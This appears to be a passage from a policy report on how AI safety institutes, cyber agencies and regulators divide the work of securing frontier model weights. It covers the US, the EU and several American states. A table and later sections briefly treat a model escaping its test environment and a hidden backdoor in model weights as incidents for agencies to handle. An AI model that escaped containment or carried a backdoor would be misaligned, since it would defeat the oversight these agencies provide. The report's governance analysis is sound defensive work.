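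The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to complete its work, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its report to Trump is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Press accounts of the charter also mention a possible legal duty for developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. That duty could cover the theft of weights, but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

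Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is building a system through which developers would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan reports that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification. The day after the charter was adopted, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on incidents, which asks developers to report an agent's behaviour to CAISSI and the NSA. Unless the agencies connect the two systems, a developer may have to report the same incident twice.

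CAISSI may also have lost some of its leaders to the White House. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the president's science and technology office. The only source CNA cites for the plan is an unidentified White House official, who blamed problems in coordinating with Commerce. An unidentified Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. Each official's account favours their own side, so it is hard to tell who had been uncooperative.

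If the move goes ahead, officials working close to Cairncross could make sure that test results reach the people who set security policy. But CAISI is small, and it would lose experienced managers it may not be able to replace. Its careers page listed six teams at the end of September, and none was hiring.

### CISA's absence

CISA has no public role in the task force. The June order had made it one of the three agencies responsible for testing models' hacking abilities, but by November the administration had left it out of public discussions of the task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Experts said the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA may still contribute through its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, which is among the departments the task force will coordinate with.

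The memorandum had already given other agencies the leading role in protecting the weights, so CISA's absence matters more for the companies around a developer, such as its suppliers and the utilities that serve its data centres. A thief may try to get in through one of these companies, and CISA already works with many of them.

In October, Senators Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton asking for a comprehensive national strategy for AI safety and cyber defence. They wrote again on 18 November to call for faster use of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for AI agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026). The November letter mostly concerns harm that AI could do to other systems, such as banks and government websites, rather than the theft of models.

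The letter followed a week of large technology failures. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, suggested that AI might be the cause, citing someone in the technology industry whom he wouldn't name. But the transportation secretary had ruled out that the aviation authority's AI planning tool played a role in the halt to flights, which investigators traced to a router upgrade. Microsoft blamed its outage on an earlier network upgrade, Freedom Bunker reports. Mullin would get more useful advice on such questions from CISA, which is part of his department, than from an anonymous contact.

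The table shows where a developer would probably turn under the arrangements in place by late November. Those arrangements include another new body, a Justice Department task force meant to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

| What the developer needs | Who would handle it | Where the role comes from |
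|---|---|---|
| Help protecting weights or vetting staff | The Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA | Memorandum of 5 June |
| A decision on whether a model is unusually good at hacking | The NSA's director | Order of 2 June |
| Tests for biological or chemical risks | CAISSI | The Commerce Department's task list |
| Somewhere to report an intrusion | CISA and law enforcement | Existing law and the October guidance |
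| Somewhere to report an agent's misbehaviour | CAISSI and the NSA, and perhaps the task force | The October guidance and the task force's plans |
| Prosecution of a thief | The Justice Department | Criminal law |

### A centre without its own law

CAISI doesn't seem to have its own statute. The careers page, updated on 30 September, traces its role to Lutnick's decision and the Action Plan. Congress funds the centre through NIST, which does have a basis in law, but that arrangement doesn't require a separate centre for testing advanced AI.

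Members of both parties have tried to change this. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill to write the centre into law and said the centre probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is about nine times its 2026 budget. In February 2026 Cantwell and the Republican senator Todd Young introduced another bill. A software industry association praised it as a way to strengthen the centre, in a statement published by Young's office (*Future of AI Innovation*, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law.

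The centre's formal tasks barely changed in 2026. The list on NIST's website in late November was almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and it still made CAISSI the leader of unclassified evaluations. In the meantime, though, the White House had put other agencies in charge of testing for hacking and of protecting developers, had reportedly stopped CAISI's publications for a time, and was reportedly taking some of its managers.

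A law could have prevented some of this. The June order and memorandum contain a standard clause that preserves any authority the law gives to a department or agency. If Congress had made the centre responsible for testing advanced models and publishing the results, that clause would have protected those tasks. The president could still have brought in the NSA, but officials would have found it much harder to stop publication with a private instruction.

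The lack of a law also let the White House involve the NSA without waiting for Congress when models' hacking abilities improved quickly in the spring of 2026. This probably improved weight security, because developers who want government help now have a clearer route to the agencies that know most about foreign spies. But that help depends on executive direction, as CAISI's role does. A later president could withdraw it with another memorandum, and the current one gives developers no right they could enforce in court.

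## Laws that require weight security, and who checks

The European Union's AI Act and a California law require developers to protect their model weights, unlike the British code and the American memorandum. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add its own requirement a year later. Someone has to judge whether a developer has done enough to comply, which is hard when the law doesn't specify how much protection is required.

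### The European duty

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *Recital 114* explains that the duty is the same whether the developer offers the model by itself or builds it into a product.

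The article doesn't define "adequate" or mention weights, although another recital lists securing the weights as one way to protect a model. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Under *Article 55*, those who follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show that they comply by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is more specific. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter sets a "security goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. It must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do. The developer chooses measures to meet the goal, including protections for unreleased weights.

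This minimum is close to RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The code doesn't automatically include foreign intelligence services, but a developer with one of the world's most capable models could hardly claim not to expect them. In August, Anthropic admitted that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders. A regulator could find it hard to decide whether a company that openly reports such a weakness has breached its duty or still has "adequate" security.

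The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a model with openly available weights is more capable. To apply the exemption, someone has to compare closed models with open ones, as safety institutes already do. The result can change whenever a developer releases new weights.

### The AI Office and ENISA

The AI Office, part of the Commission, evaluates models and enforces the rules on them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that from that date the Commission could request information, access models to evaluate them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their annual turnover.

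Combining the two roles helps weight security because the AI Office can find out how dangerous a model is and then judge whether it is protected well enough for that level of danger. In Britain, nobody has a clear public duty to do both. However, a developer may be less open with evaluators who can fine it. The Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but that doesn't stop the Commission from using what it learns against the developer.

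Testing a model also reveals little about who can copy its weights, so the AI Office has to rely mainly on its power to request information. The Commission used that power within weeks. On 26 August, a spokesman said it had asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. The requests followed the summer's hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

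The Commission didn't name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, said the requests didn't cover every provider because officials had already held close discussions with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which cites Euractiv. Legal powers and informal cooperation can evidently coexist, at least at first. But a written reply is the developer's own account of its defences, so officials need some way to check it.

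The AI Office has few people for this work. Answering a question from the European Parliament, Virkkunen said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request, and security is only part of what those staff do.

Article 55 gives the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, no formal role, but Agence Europe reports that ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, including that department's cybersecurity unit. Despina Spanou, an official in the department, said that talks on revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which sets ENISA's mandate, could identify gaps related to AI.

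Europe almost reverses the usual arrangement, because its AI evaluators have legal powers over developers while its cyber agency has had to depend on goodwill. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, but nothing suggests that ENISA could have demanded it. In July the Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, describes it as mostly recommendations and says Brussels was relying on negotiated access to American models. Although the EU has its own evaluators, the text of the plan circulated by the Council of the EU cites the British institute's research on how quickly models' hacking abilities are growing.

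### Three American states

The Illinois law closely follows those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws' main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The clause covers threats from inside and outside the company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in early July 2026, uses the same words.

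These clauses don't set a minimum level of security. A developer that promises SL2 and achieves it complies, while one that promises SL4 and achieves only SL3 may not. A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise less. Publishing the framework may counteract this, since customers, journalists and rivals can see a weak promise. But developers may redact details that would endanger their security if published, and outsiders often need those details to judge the promise.

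The table compares the laws. The American penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Duty to protect weights | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk; enforceable since August 2026 | The AI Office | 3 percent of annual turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow security practices; since January 2026 | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | $1 million |
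| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework; from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Publish and follow security practices; from January 2028 | An auditor the developer hires; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

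The text of the Illinois Act gives January 2028 as the date for the framework, as does the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, instead dates the duty to January 2027, when much of the Act takes effect.

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 3 percent of revenue, while a $3 million fine would be 0.006 percent. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited the reporting requirement for some types of incident to those that actually cause harm.

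California and Illinois require developers to report unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model without hurting anyone, the developer might have no duty under these laws to tell the state until the theft led to such harm, perhaps a year later.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, which developers must commission every year starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can impose security conditions, such as a ban on taking notes away. A redacted report goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general.

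The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the Act doesn't specifically require expertise in network security. A firm that can test models for dangerous abilities could therefore qualify without anyone who can test a data centre's defences. The firm would probably hire such people, since weight security is one of the ten things the framework must cover.

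Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may have no experience of formal audits. It suggests that firms experienced in cybersecurity audits could acquire the missing expertise by 2028.

None of the three states appears to give a safety institute a role in checking weight security. CAISI could still have an indirect influence, because developers must explain how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks, and CAISI helps write voluntary standards. Illinois will also let a developer comply with federal rules or guidance instead, if the state agency finds them equivalent. But the federal scheme would need its own independent audits, so CAISI's current guidelines are unlikely to qualify.

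### How other industries check

Companies in other American industries have had to protect dangerous or sensitive things for decades. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven such regimes for RAND and drew some lessons from the government's approval scheme for cloud services. They wanted to know what persuades companies to spend more on security than they otherwise would.

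| What the regime protects | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | CISA | CISA | Its cybersecurity guidance went more than a decade without an update; its legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Nuclear power plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The same commission | It can suspend or revoke a plant's licence |
| The electricity grid | An industry body, with federal approval | The industry body and the federal regulator | Some companies didn't fully comply while the standards were voluntary |
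| Payment card data | An industry council | Outside assessors and automated scans | Some scanners missed known weaknesses |
| Health records | The federal health department | The same department | Proactive audits found widespread failures |
| Classified information held by contractors | The Defense Department | One of its security agencies | It can end a contractor's access to classified work |
| Other sensitive defence information | The Defense Department | At first the contractors themselves, now often outside assessors | Audits in 2019 found basic protections missing |

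In most of the government-run regimes, the body that sets the standard also checks compliance. The chemical regime is the most relevant because its regulator, CISA, is a cyber agency. CISA's inspectors worked with each plant on a security plan suited to the site, and could accept alternative measures that met the same objective. A cyber agency can therefore be an inspector if a law makes it one, although Britain's NCSC has chosen to reassure companies that it isn't.

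The study's clearest finding is that companies' own assurances aren't enough. For years the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors had also vouched for their own security, but the 2019 audits found that some lacked multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity that RAND expects even at SL1. These industries weren't unusually careless and the requirements weren't obscure, so there is little reason to expect AI developers to do better. California's law also relies on companies' own assurances, as do the Commission's written requests unless officials follow them up.

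A regime also needs enough inspectors. The health regime covers more than a million organisations, and its investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. AI regulators have an advantage because very few companies train the most capable models, so inspectors could spend weeks at each company.

Mitch and colleagues say they couldn't determine which regimes produce the best security, because little data on companies' performance is public. They looked almost entirely at the United States, and few of the people they interviewed worked for AI developers. Their evidence is better on what makes companies comply than on whether compliance prevents theft.

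### RAND's options for AI

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to apply these lessons to AI:

- A regulator: Congress makes security standards mandatory for developers of high-risk models and gives a public body the power to enforce them.
- A condition of sale: developers must meet security standards before federal agencies can use their models, and outside assessors check them.
- Industry certification: a consortium of developers writes the standards, has members audited and can expel those that fall short.
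- Voluntary cooperation: the government helps with standards, intelligence, staff vetting and tests of developers' defences, but imposes no requirements.

They don't recommend any one of the four options. They rate the regulator highest for security and compliance but also as the heaviest burden on industry, and voluntary cooperation lowest for security and compliance but the lightest burden. They think the choice depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI is and how far one expects market incentives to lead companies to protect it. A government that thinks a stolen model could cause a catastrophe has good reason to choose the regulator, because the other three options leave developers free not to take part.

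In their sketch of the first option, CAISI would be the regulator, with a new name and a board that the president appoints. It would sort developers into three tiers by the computing power used in training. The top tier would start at 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure as in the state laws. Developers in that tier would have to show that they could resist attacks by national governments. They would report serious security incidents within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare what they found with the developer's security plan.

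A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline to fix the problem, perhaps 30 days for a critical one. Fines for the worst violations would begin at $10 million and rise daily, up to a limit such as 2 percent of annual revenue. The regulator could also halt the training or release of a model until the developer fixed its security.

Sorting models by computing power is convenient because a regulator can do it before anyone tests them. But it is crude, because further training can make a model more dangerous without moving it to a higher tier. A safety institute's test results would be a better basis for sorting, with computing power used only to decide which models to test first.

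### Can an institute that relies on goodwill inspect?

CAISSI and the British institute can't act as inspectors with their present powers, because an inspector must be able to see records a developer might prefer to hide and to return even if the developer objects. The electricity industry first relied on voluntary standards. Its standards body found that some companies didn't fully comply and eventually asked Congress for legal powers, which it got in 2005.

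A legislature could give an institute such powers too. The main worry is that developers would then stop volunteering their unreleased models for testing. Mitch and colleagues' cases are somewhat reassuring, since inspectors in several industries also advise companies, and regulators mostly save penalties for serious or repeated violations. But a nuclear plant's operator can't refuse to deal with its regulator, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what an AI developer would do when it still had a choice. A law that made inspection compulsory would probably have to make model testing compulsory as well, as the EU has done.

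Legal powers wouldn't give an AI safety institute the skills to test developers' defences. In RAND's sketch, red teams from the NSA or CISA would attack those defences and report the results to the institute. CISA has reportedly lost its red team, so the NSA would probably do this work.

It therefore seems better to give inspection powers to a separate regulator or a cyber agency, and have the institute tell it which models need the strongest protection. The inspector could demand evidence, while the institute could keep testing models without having to set fines. The AI Office's experience will show whether combining the roles works better. So far it has mostly asked questions, and the Commission doesn't seem to have fined any developer for failing to protect its weights.

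## Ways of writing the boundary into a mandate

A government has to write down where the safety institute's job ends and the cyber agency's begins, whether it creates an inspector or relies on cooperation. It may do this in a law, an executive order or a minister's statement. The wording matters most during an incident, when nobody has time to negotiate, and when budgets are set, because both bodies may want the same work or neither may.

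### Six types of boundary

A mandate can limit an institute's scope in at least six ways, and most real mandates combine two or three of them.

- By hazard: the mandate lists the risks the institute works on. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal published in November without an author's name, calls for a scale of AI hazards covering "weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and loss of control".
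- By function: the mandate says what the institute may do about a risk, such as evaluate and research it, and what it may not do, such as respond to incidents or enforce rules. The British government set a limit of this kind in 2023 when it described its institute as "not a regulator".
- By asset: the mandate says which files or systems the institute is responsible for. An American draft bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), contains a definition that would suit such a clause. It defines a model as the "set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function".
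- By classification: the institute handles public or commercially sensitive information, and a security agency handles secrets. CAISSI's task list makes it the leader of "unclassified" evaluations.
- By exclusion: the mandate says what a body must leave alone. The examiners proposed in the November framework would be "strictly focused on national security, not content moderation or business decisions".
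- By lead agency: the mandate puts one body in charge of a task and obliges it to work with others. The June executive order tells the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws "in coordination with NSA and CISA", according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Some of these clauses apply to developers or inspectors and not to institutes, but the wording would work in much the same way.

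The first institutes' mandates were limited by both hazard and function. Araujo and colleagues explain the narrow subject by arguing that ministries that already oversee fields such as health or transport can deal with AI there, but the most advanced models change so quickly that a government benefits from a dedicated body to keep up.

Other governments set up their institutes differently. Singapore repurposed its Digital Trust Centre, an existing research body, and France's evaluation centre was part of a national approach that gave more weight to innovation. A government that reuses an existing body should check what the old mandate covers, since the new institute may inherit limits or duties that nobody chose for it.

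### Four test cases

The table gives our own judgement of how each type of boundary would apply to four cases from earlier sections. We assume the country also has a cyber agency. A gap means neither body clearly has to do an important part of the work, and a double claim means both could reasonably say they were in charge of it. For the last row, we assume the cyber agency leads on attacks against AI systems and must consult the institute.

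| Boundary | Stolen weights | Distillation | Model leaves its test environment | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Double claim: the theft is a cyberattack, and the thief could cause any harm on the list | Gap: copying abilities isn't on the list | Double claim: it is both loss of control and an intrusion | Gap until the backdoor causes a listed harm |
| Function | Clear, but nobody inspects the defences | Clear: one body traces accounts, the other measures what the copy learned | Clear: one contains the intrusion, the other studies the model | Institute looks for it, but nobody can order its removal |
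| Asset | Double claim: the institute's file is on the cyber agency's kind of server | Gap: the file never leaves | Double claim: the institute's model is in someone else's network | Clear once it is in the weights; gap while it is in the training data |
| Classification | Double claim | Double claim | Double claim | Double claim |
| Exclusion | Double claim | Gap if breaking terms of use counts as a business matter | Double claim | Double claim |
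| Lead agency | Clear | Gap if copying through an ordinary account isn't an "attack" | Gap on the developer's side, since nobody attacked it | Clear lead, but the institute has the skills |

The limit by function works best because it is based on tasks. However, it excludes some work from the institute's mandate without assigning that work to anyone else. If the institute finds a backdoor in a model that hospitals are using, it can warn the developer and ministers, but another body needs the power to have the model withdrawn.

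A carefully worded hazard list can cover theft. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Because the definition includes storage, it plausibly covers a developer that keeps a dangerous model on a badly protected server.

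Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, is less clear on this point. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A stolen model has left its developer's control, but the phrase more naturally describes a model acting by itself. A court order would also do little about a theft, because it would bind only the developer.

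An asset clause, which makes the institute responsible for a specific asset such as model weights, gives it more ordinary work than it may expect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* describes protecting frontier AI as a mix of existing and new practices, and includes physical security among the existing ones. An institute responsible for "the weights" would therefore also be responsible for locks and staff passes. A definition limited to weights would also leave out research insights and the code that runs the model.

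Classification works worst as a boundary because it divides information rather than tasks. Suppose an institute is helping a developer respond to a theft, and the cyber agency identifies the thief from a secret source. Part of the case is now classified, but the developer still needs help from both bodies. Outsiders may also be unable to tell where a classified boundary lies. In October the administration had still not published its framework for testing models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that this left unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to the British institute, which depends on access to American models.

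Four of the six types may leave distillation uncovered. Mandate writers tend to think of intruders and accidents, but a paying customer can also copy a model's abilities by querying it many times. The simplest remedy is to mention this kind of unauthorised copying explicitly in the mandate.

A good mandate would probably start by listing functions, then name a lead body for each task that more than one could claim. A hazard list is still useful for setting priorities within those tasks.

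### What published proposals give each agency

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a memo on 14 May 2026, less than three weeks before the June order. Brianna Rosen, one of its three authors, later judged that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't fully at SL3. The memo recommended that federal agencies speed up standards for high-security data centres, test advanced protections with industry, and offer voluntary threat detection for the infrastructure that holds model weights, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*. It also recommended strengthening CAISI and creating a central federal hub for information about AI risks.

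The memo's cyber tasks went to other bodies. Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks* names the NSA, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as the agencies that should get better at detecting AI-enabled attacks and supporting defenders. This is close to a division by function. Voluntary threat detection would probably help weight security most, but a developer would have to trust the government to monitor traffic around its most valuable files.

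The November framework is more demanding. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. The precedents are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A team of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. The examiners would check whether each model's safeguards match its risk and protect it from theft.

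This would fill the inspection gap, and examiners who are present during development could notice when a new checkpoint needs stronger protection. But the framework doesn't name CAISI, the NSA or CISA, or say which agency would employ the examiners. It also assigns the hazard scale to at least five kinds of agency without choosing one to lead, so finishing in six months seems optimistic. A developer might also argue that the ban on examining business decisions covers its security budget.

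In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by Just Security on 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If they are right, an exclusion clause should state that it does not cover weight security. The article is about presidential action, which is quick, but a later president can undo it.

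Two of the bills before or near Congress divide the work more sharply. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review each model. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

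Anthropic's draft would instead give the Commerce Department the central role. Developers would report serious incidents to it, outside evaluators would register with it, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

| Proposal | CAISSI | NSA | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS memo | More capacity to meet national security needs | Detect AI-enabled attacks and support defenders | The same as the NSA |
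| November framework | Not named; its parent, NIST, would help set hazard levels | Not named; defence and intelligence agencies would help set hazard levels | Not named |
| American AI Security Act | Its parent department would write the rules | Review models before release | More staff and money, which Gottheimer wants separately from the bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Its parent department would receive reports and could go to court | Could not suspend a model | Could not suspend a model |

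The IAPS memo fits the working criterion best, because it strengthens the testing centre's ability to test and leaves work on attackers to the agencies that know them. The American AI Security Act fits it worst. The NSA's reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, and a signals intelligence agency has no obvious advantage in testing for those weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances, which is a reason for the government to do the tests but doesn't show that the NSA should do all of them. Anthropic's draft has a clear lead agency, but Anthropic would itself be subject to the law and may prefer a regulator that can act only through a court.

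Congress could end up dividing the work by committee rather than by task, since each committee has some reason to favour the agency it oversees. The American AI Security Act went to two House committees, one for energy and commerce and one for intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The bills are also changing. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the Frontier Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents, and her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

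### An illustration for a mid-sized country

The following allocation is this report's own example, for an imaginary country. The country has a safety institute with 30 technical staff, a cyber agency with several hundred people, and a technology regulator that can demand documents. No leading AI developer has its headquarters there, but one foreign developer keeps a copy of its model weights in a data centre in the country to serve local customers.

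| Task | Lead | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how dangerous each model would be if stolen | Institute | Cyber agency, on likely thieves |
| Advise on protecting weights | Cyber agency | Institute, on which models come first |
| Respond to a theft or intrusion | Cyber agency | Institute and police |
| Trace distillation campaigns | Cyber agency | Institute, on what the copies can do |
| Contain a model that leaves its test environment | Cyber agency | Institute, on which similar models to pause |
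| Explain the model's behaviour and advise on safer tests | Institute | Cyber agency, with network logs |
| Look for backdoors in models the government uses | Institute | Cyber agency, on suppliers |
| Write the security standard | Cyber agency | Institute, on when stronger protection should apply |
| Inspect the data centre and order fixes | Regulator | Cyber agency; institute for specialised checks |

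The institute leads three of the nine tasks and supports the other six. Thirty people can't do all of that at once, so the danger ratings should come first, since the cyber agency's advice depends on them.

Four short clauses could give this table legal effect:

- Functions: "The institute measures what advanced AI models can and will do. It does not lead the response to intrusions or inspect companies."
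- Leads: "The cyber agency leads on protecting model weights, on unauthorised copying of a model by any method, and on intrusions by people or AI agents. It consults the institute whenever its advice depends on a model's abilities or behaviour."
- Information: "During an incident, each body gives the other the logs, transcripts and test results it needs within 24 hours. A body that withholds something to protect a source or a company's confidence says so and provides a summary."
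- Gaps and review: "If a task has no lead, the cyber agency takes it until the minister names one, within five working days. The minister reviews the allocation every year and after any serious incident, and publishes the result."

The words "by any method" cover distillation. "People or AI agents" means nobody has to establish who or what broke in before calling the cyber agency. The information clause lets either body withhold information to protect secret sources or companies that reported an incident in confidence, but the other body can see each refusal. The regulator is left out of this exchange because companies might otherwise delay asking for help.

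Suppose staff at the data centre notice on a Monday evening that a contractor's account has sent 300 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. The model's file is 1 terabyte, so the thief may have 30 percent of it, and RAND advises developers to assume that 10 percent is enough to be useful. The cyber agency has the account closed and starts tracing the address. By Tuesday evening it has to give the institute the logs, and the institute has to estimate what someone could do with those parts of the model.

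At this point the allocation may fail if the developer has never let the institute test the model, because the institute then has no results to work from. No clause about domestic bodies can fix this. The British or American institute may have results, but under Thurnherr's proposed rules it might not share them, and the cyber agency would then have to assume the worst. A mid-sized country therefore needs to arrange access in advance, perhaps by making some testing a condition for storing the weights of a highly capable model there.

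The clauses also have drawbacks. A duty to share within 24 hours will sometimes distract people trying to stop an intruder, and the cyber agency may by default get tasks it does badly. The five-day limit is meant to keep those default assignments short.

### How a boundary fails

Even a well-written boundary can stop working, and the signs often appear before an incident does.

A gap exists when no one does a necessary task. The clearest sign is that each body, when asked, says the other is responsible. A less obvious sign is that the task is in the mandate but has no staff or budget. Britain may have a gap, since no public body there has a clear duty to say which models need the strongest protection.

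Developers can see duplication more easily than ministers can, because they get two requests for the same logs or two sets of advice about the same server. Some overlap is worth keeping, since two teams that test a model separately can catch each other's mistakes. Overlap becomes wasteful when neither team knows about the other, as could happen in the United States if the two new channels for reporting incidents stay separate.

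Drift happens when an agency's work changes but the text of its mandate stays the same. CAISI's task list hardly changed in 2026, although the White House gave much of the neighbouring work to other agencies. A yearly comparison of how staff spend their time with what the mandate says would reveal drift. Drift may be a sensible response to a new threat, in which case the government should change the text to match.

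Absorption happens when a stronger agency takes over an institute's decisions without formally abolishing the institute. The agency's people fill the senior posts, its officials approve publications, and results that used to be public become secret. Hashim reports in *The AI midterms have already begun* that the British institute hired the former head of AI at GCHQ, the NCSC's parent organisation, as its interim director. The appointment alone is weak evidence of absorption, because an institute that works with the NCSC benefits from a director who knows it, and the institute still publishes detailed results. The evidence is stronger in the United States, where the White House reportedly stopped CAISI's public assessments for a time and later planned to take three of its senior officials.

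Cyber agencies can lose influence in the same way, as CISA's absence from the Super Intelligence Force suggests. Even if an agency keeps its legal duties, it will find them hard to carry out when it isn't invited to the meetings.
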